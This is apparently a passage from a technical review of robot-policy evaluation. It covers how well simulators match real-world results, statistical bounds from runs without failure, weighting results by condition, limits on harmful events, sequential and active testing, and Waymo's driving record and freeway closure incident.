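Simulators often rank policies correctly. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores for picking up objects and results from 752 RoboArena trials. Simulated success rates match real ones less closely. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the paired episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm.

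Some of these errors have simple causes. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in a bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place. Weighing the bin beforehand would have exposed the mismatch.

A simulator can rank policies correctly overall and still misestimate how much a moved camera or a new background will hurt their performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also checks whether a simulator reproduces the pattern of failures across kinds of change. This check requires matching changes in simulation and the real world. The Toyota team warn that their simulated and real results under changed conditions aren't directly comparable, because they introduced the changes differently.

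In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan et al. (2026) matched the changes more closely. They tested ACT on five tasks in the ordinary scene and with six changes, such as a different table colour or a resized object, and ran 20 real trials for each combination. Simulated and real success rates had an R² of 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7.

The relative effects of the changes agreed better. After dividing each success rate by the rate in the ordinary scene, the researchers found an average difference of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and reality. A change that halves the success rate on the real robot might therefore appear to preserve 38% or 62% of it in simulation. Part of the difference is sampling noise, since a success rate from 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 points. One of the six changes was also a weak test because it removed the instruction, which ACT seems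 to ignore.

Kim and colleagues trained one set of their five versions for LIBERO-PRO and another for the real robot, which allows another comparison. The versions differ in which of the network's tokens, its internal units of information, make the prediction about the camera's view.

| Version of π0.5 | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | Real robot, unseen pot layout |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 48.8% | 39% |
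| 16 added tokens | 45.9% | 33% |
| 256 added tokens | 45.3% | 30% |
| 256 added tokens at fixed positions | 54.5% | 42% |
| Image tokens | 60.9% | 64% |

The versions rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But each real score comes from only 33 trials, and the 95% interval for the version without prediction runs from 21% to 58%, so a repeat could easily reorder the lower four. With the blurred camera, a change that this LIBERO-PRO test doesn't include, the version with 256 added tokens came first instead.

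The evidence on safety is similar. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in matched simulated and real scenes, under familiar conditions and with changes to the target or location. Across the 12 combinations, simulated and real results correlated at 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation. The researchers conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is. The correlations support the first conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because they pool policies, scenes and changes, so a simulator that only reproduced which scene was harder could also produce high correlations.

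These results support using a simulator to choose which policies and changes to test on the robot, but not using a simulated success rate to decide that a policy is reliable enough to deploy.

### How much a perfect score can establish

Suppose the ball-picking arm succeeds in all 50 of its real trials. Its true failure rate could still be several per cent, because a policy that fails occasionally will often get through 50 runs by luck. The highest failure rate consistent with n successes in a row, at 95% confidence, is

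$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A policy with this failure rate would have a 5% chance of completing all n runs. For 50 runs, the limit is 5.8%.

| Successful runs in a row | Failure rate could be as high as | Robot time at 30 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 2.5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 25 hours |

One failure in 50 runs raises the limit to 9.1%. For the ACT policies that succeeded in 37 of Cowling's 40 rollouts, the limit is about 18%.

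The formula assumes that the runs are independent and come from the conditions the robot will face. Repeating a few starting arrangements makes the runs less independent, as the T-shirt trials show. If 50 runs consist of five repeats from each of ten starts, and the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the effective sample size formula from the theory section gives about 17 independent runs. The limit then rises from 5.8% to about 16%.

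The policy might fail every time in conditions that nobody tested, so these have to be counted separately. If they make up 5% of the robot's working runs, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 5.8% + 5%, or 10.5%, even after 50 successes. More trials in the tested conditions can't bring this figure below 5%.

### Weighting the results by condition

As the LIBERO-Plus scores showed, the better of two policies can depend on how often each change occurs. The same is true of FastWAM and π0.5 in the simulated LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests. FastWAM succeeds in 97.8% of nominal rollouts and 70.1% of those with a runtime intervention, while π0.5 succeeds in 93.3% and 73.8%. If a share q of the runs includes an intervention, their expected success rates in per cent are

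$$S_{\text{FastWAM}}=97.8-27.7q,\qquad S_{\pi_{0.5}}=93.3-19.5q$$

The two lines cross when q is about 0.55.

| Share of runs with an intervention | FastWAM | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| 20% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 55% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 75.6% | 77.7% |

At a site where something changes during one run in five, FastWAM is the better choice despite its lower score under interventions. However, the share of runs with interventions above which π0.5 becomes the better choice is sensitive to small errors in the scores. If FastWAM trailed by 2 points under interventions instead of 3.7, that share would be 69%.

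The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's average applies to the site. Like the LIBERO-Plus total, that average covers many kinds of change but isn't weighted by how often each one happens. Suppose the camera moves in half of the runs at a real site and the other half are undisturbed. Based on the benchmark average, π0.5 would be expected to succeed in 83.6% of runs. But it scores only 16.3% with a moving camera, so the correct estimate is 54.8%.

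Better weights have to come from the site. Staff can log a few hundred ordinary runs, with a person or an existing machine doing the job, and note the lighting, camera position, layout and any disturbance. A condition that affects 1% of runs still has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 of them, so the team should also ask the people who work there what goes wrong.

Evaluators should run enough trials in each important condition, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs at the site. If they matched the site's frequencies in the trials themselves, a condition with a 2% share would appear only once on average in 50 runs.

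### Failures that need their own limit

A weighted success rate treats all failures alike. Suppose one policy fails in 8% of runs, always by leaving the ball on the board. Another fails in 4%, but in one run out of 200 it swings the arm into someone's hand. The second policy has the higher success rate, but at 1,000 runs a day it would hit someone about five times a day.

Some harmful runs count as successes. On MANIGUARD's drawer task, GR00T N1.6 opened the drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real robot. A check of the drawer alone would pass these runs. The team therefore needs to define each harmful event separately, record it in every trial, and set a maximum rate for it that a high success rate can't offset.

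Showing with 95% confidence that a harmful event occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without one. For one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs, or 250 hours of continuous testing at 30 seconds per run. None of the three pancake policies has been shown to come close to either limit. Policy A had no collisions in 18 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15%.

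Tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation can find a problem much sooner. A world model predicted that a Gemini Robotics policy would make contact with a person's hand, and the same contact occurred when researchers recreated the scene with props. One such run can be enough to reject a policy, but it doesn't show how often the contact would happen in use. If the team can't verify that a harmful event is rare enough, it can reduce the harm instead, for example by limiting the arm's speed and force or keeping people out of its reach.

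### Stopping a comparison early

Many comparisons use more trials than they need. But repeating an ordinary statistical test after every run, and stopping as soon as one policy is significantly better, produces too many false winners, because each test is another opportunity for a chance difference to appear significant.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe N-SCORE, a test that allows a check after every pair of runs. It keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1 and changes according to

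$$X_{n}=X_{n-1}\left[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\right]$$

Here r is each policy's score in the latest run, from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how much that run changes X. The method adjusts ξ between 0 and 1 using only earlier results. The evaluator declares the new policy better once X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

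With ξ fixed at 0.5, X increases by 50% each time only the new policy succeeds and decreases by 50% each time only the old one does. To bring X above 20, the new policy needs eight wins if it has no losses, or ten if it has one.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing data from five of Toyota's long hardware tasks, which had used 500 runs. With the usual success-or-failure scores, the fastest method would have needed 376 runs. With scores for partial progress, N-SCORE would have needed 286 and an older method called WSR 260. On the simulated tasks, N-SCORE cut the number of runs by 70%, from 2,000 to 598. Most of the extra reduction came from scoring progress, which separates a policy that nearly finishes from one that does nothing.

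The guarantee requires independent runs, so it can fail if the lighting changes during the day or the gripper wears out. Stopping early can also show which policy is better while leaving its failure rate uncertain. When the task was setting a breakfast table, N-SCORE reached a decision after 12 runs per policy, but even 12 perfect runs would be compatible with a failure rate of 22%.

### Choosing which conditions to test

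An evaluator can also save runs by choosing the next condition from the results so far. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this with a version of π0 on three tasks. They varied the object's position on a grid of 121 points, the table height and the camera position, and ran all 2,331 feasible combinations on a real arm. At a minute each, the runs took about 39 hours.

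The researchers then used the full results to simulate shorter evaluations. Each began with 30 randomly chosen conditions and fitted a statistical model to predict the policy's score, and the uncertainty in that score, in every other condition. The method then repeatedly selected the most informative condition and updated the model with its result. It typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy of random testing with a budget of 100 trials.

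The method may save less in practice, because twenty to forty trials take less than an hour and an evaluator who follows it may have to move the camera or change the table height more often. It is more useful when each run takes a lot of time or money and conditions are easy to switch. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar idea to choose which pairs of policies to compare. After 400 to 500 comparisons, they reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking, which took roughly 1,000 comparisons with random pairs.

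Active selection concentrates trials on conditions where the result is uncertain, so the success rate in those trials isn't an estimate of the success rate at the site. To estimate the site's success rate, the evaluator has to weight the model's prediction for each condition by how often that condition occurs there.

Liao and colleagues also found that the effects of several changes roughly added up, which agrees with Fei and colleagues' simulated tests of pairs of changes. For example, if two changes each lowered a perfect score by 20 points, both together would lower it to 60%, compared with 64% if each independently preserved 80% of the score.

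### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's driverless cars have a field record far larger than any trial described above. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", Fortune, November 2026).

Unlike a benchmark average, Waymo's figure for the reduction in injury crashes weights each condition by how often the cars met it. It is strong evidence about injury crashes on the roads and in the weather where the cars drove during that period. But the analysis is Waymo's own, and the size of the reduction depends on how the company chose the comparable drivers. The figure may not apply to a new city, a different kind of road or later software.

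In the autumn of 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted.

The incident doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, however dangerous the manoeuvre. Even injury crashes in closures might barely change the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involved a closure, and Waymo's injury-crash rate there was ten times the average human rate. The overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%.

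The incident shows that the cars could respond dangerously to a closure, but not how often they did. Estimating that rate would require the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly. Regulators and the company stopped driverless freeway trips without waiting for such an estimate, while the service continued on city streets, where it was still providing more than half a million rides a week. In effect, they set a separate limit for freeway driving instead of relying on the overall average.

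Fortune's report doesn't attribute the failure to a learned component. A driverless car also relies on maps, hand-written rules and remote staff, so an out-of-date map could lead it into a closure, as could a perception or planning error. The incident is therefore evidence about the whole system and doesn't prove that a learned policy failed in an unfamiliar scene. Waymo's engineers could test these explanations by replaying the recorded sensor data in a simulator, once with the original map and once with the closure marked, and checking whether the car still drove into the closure.
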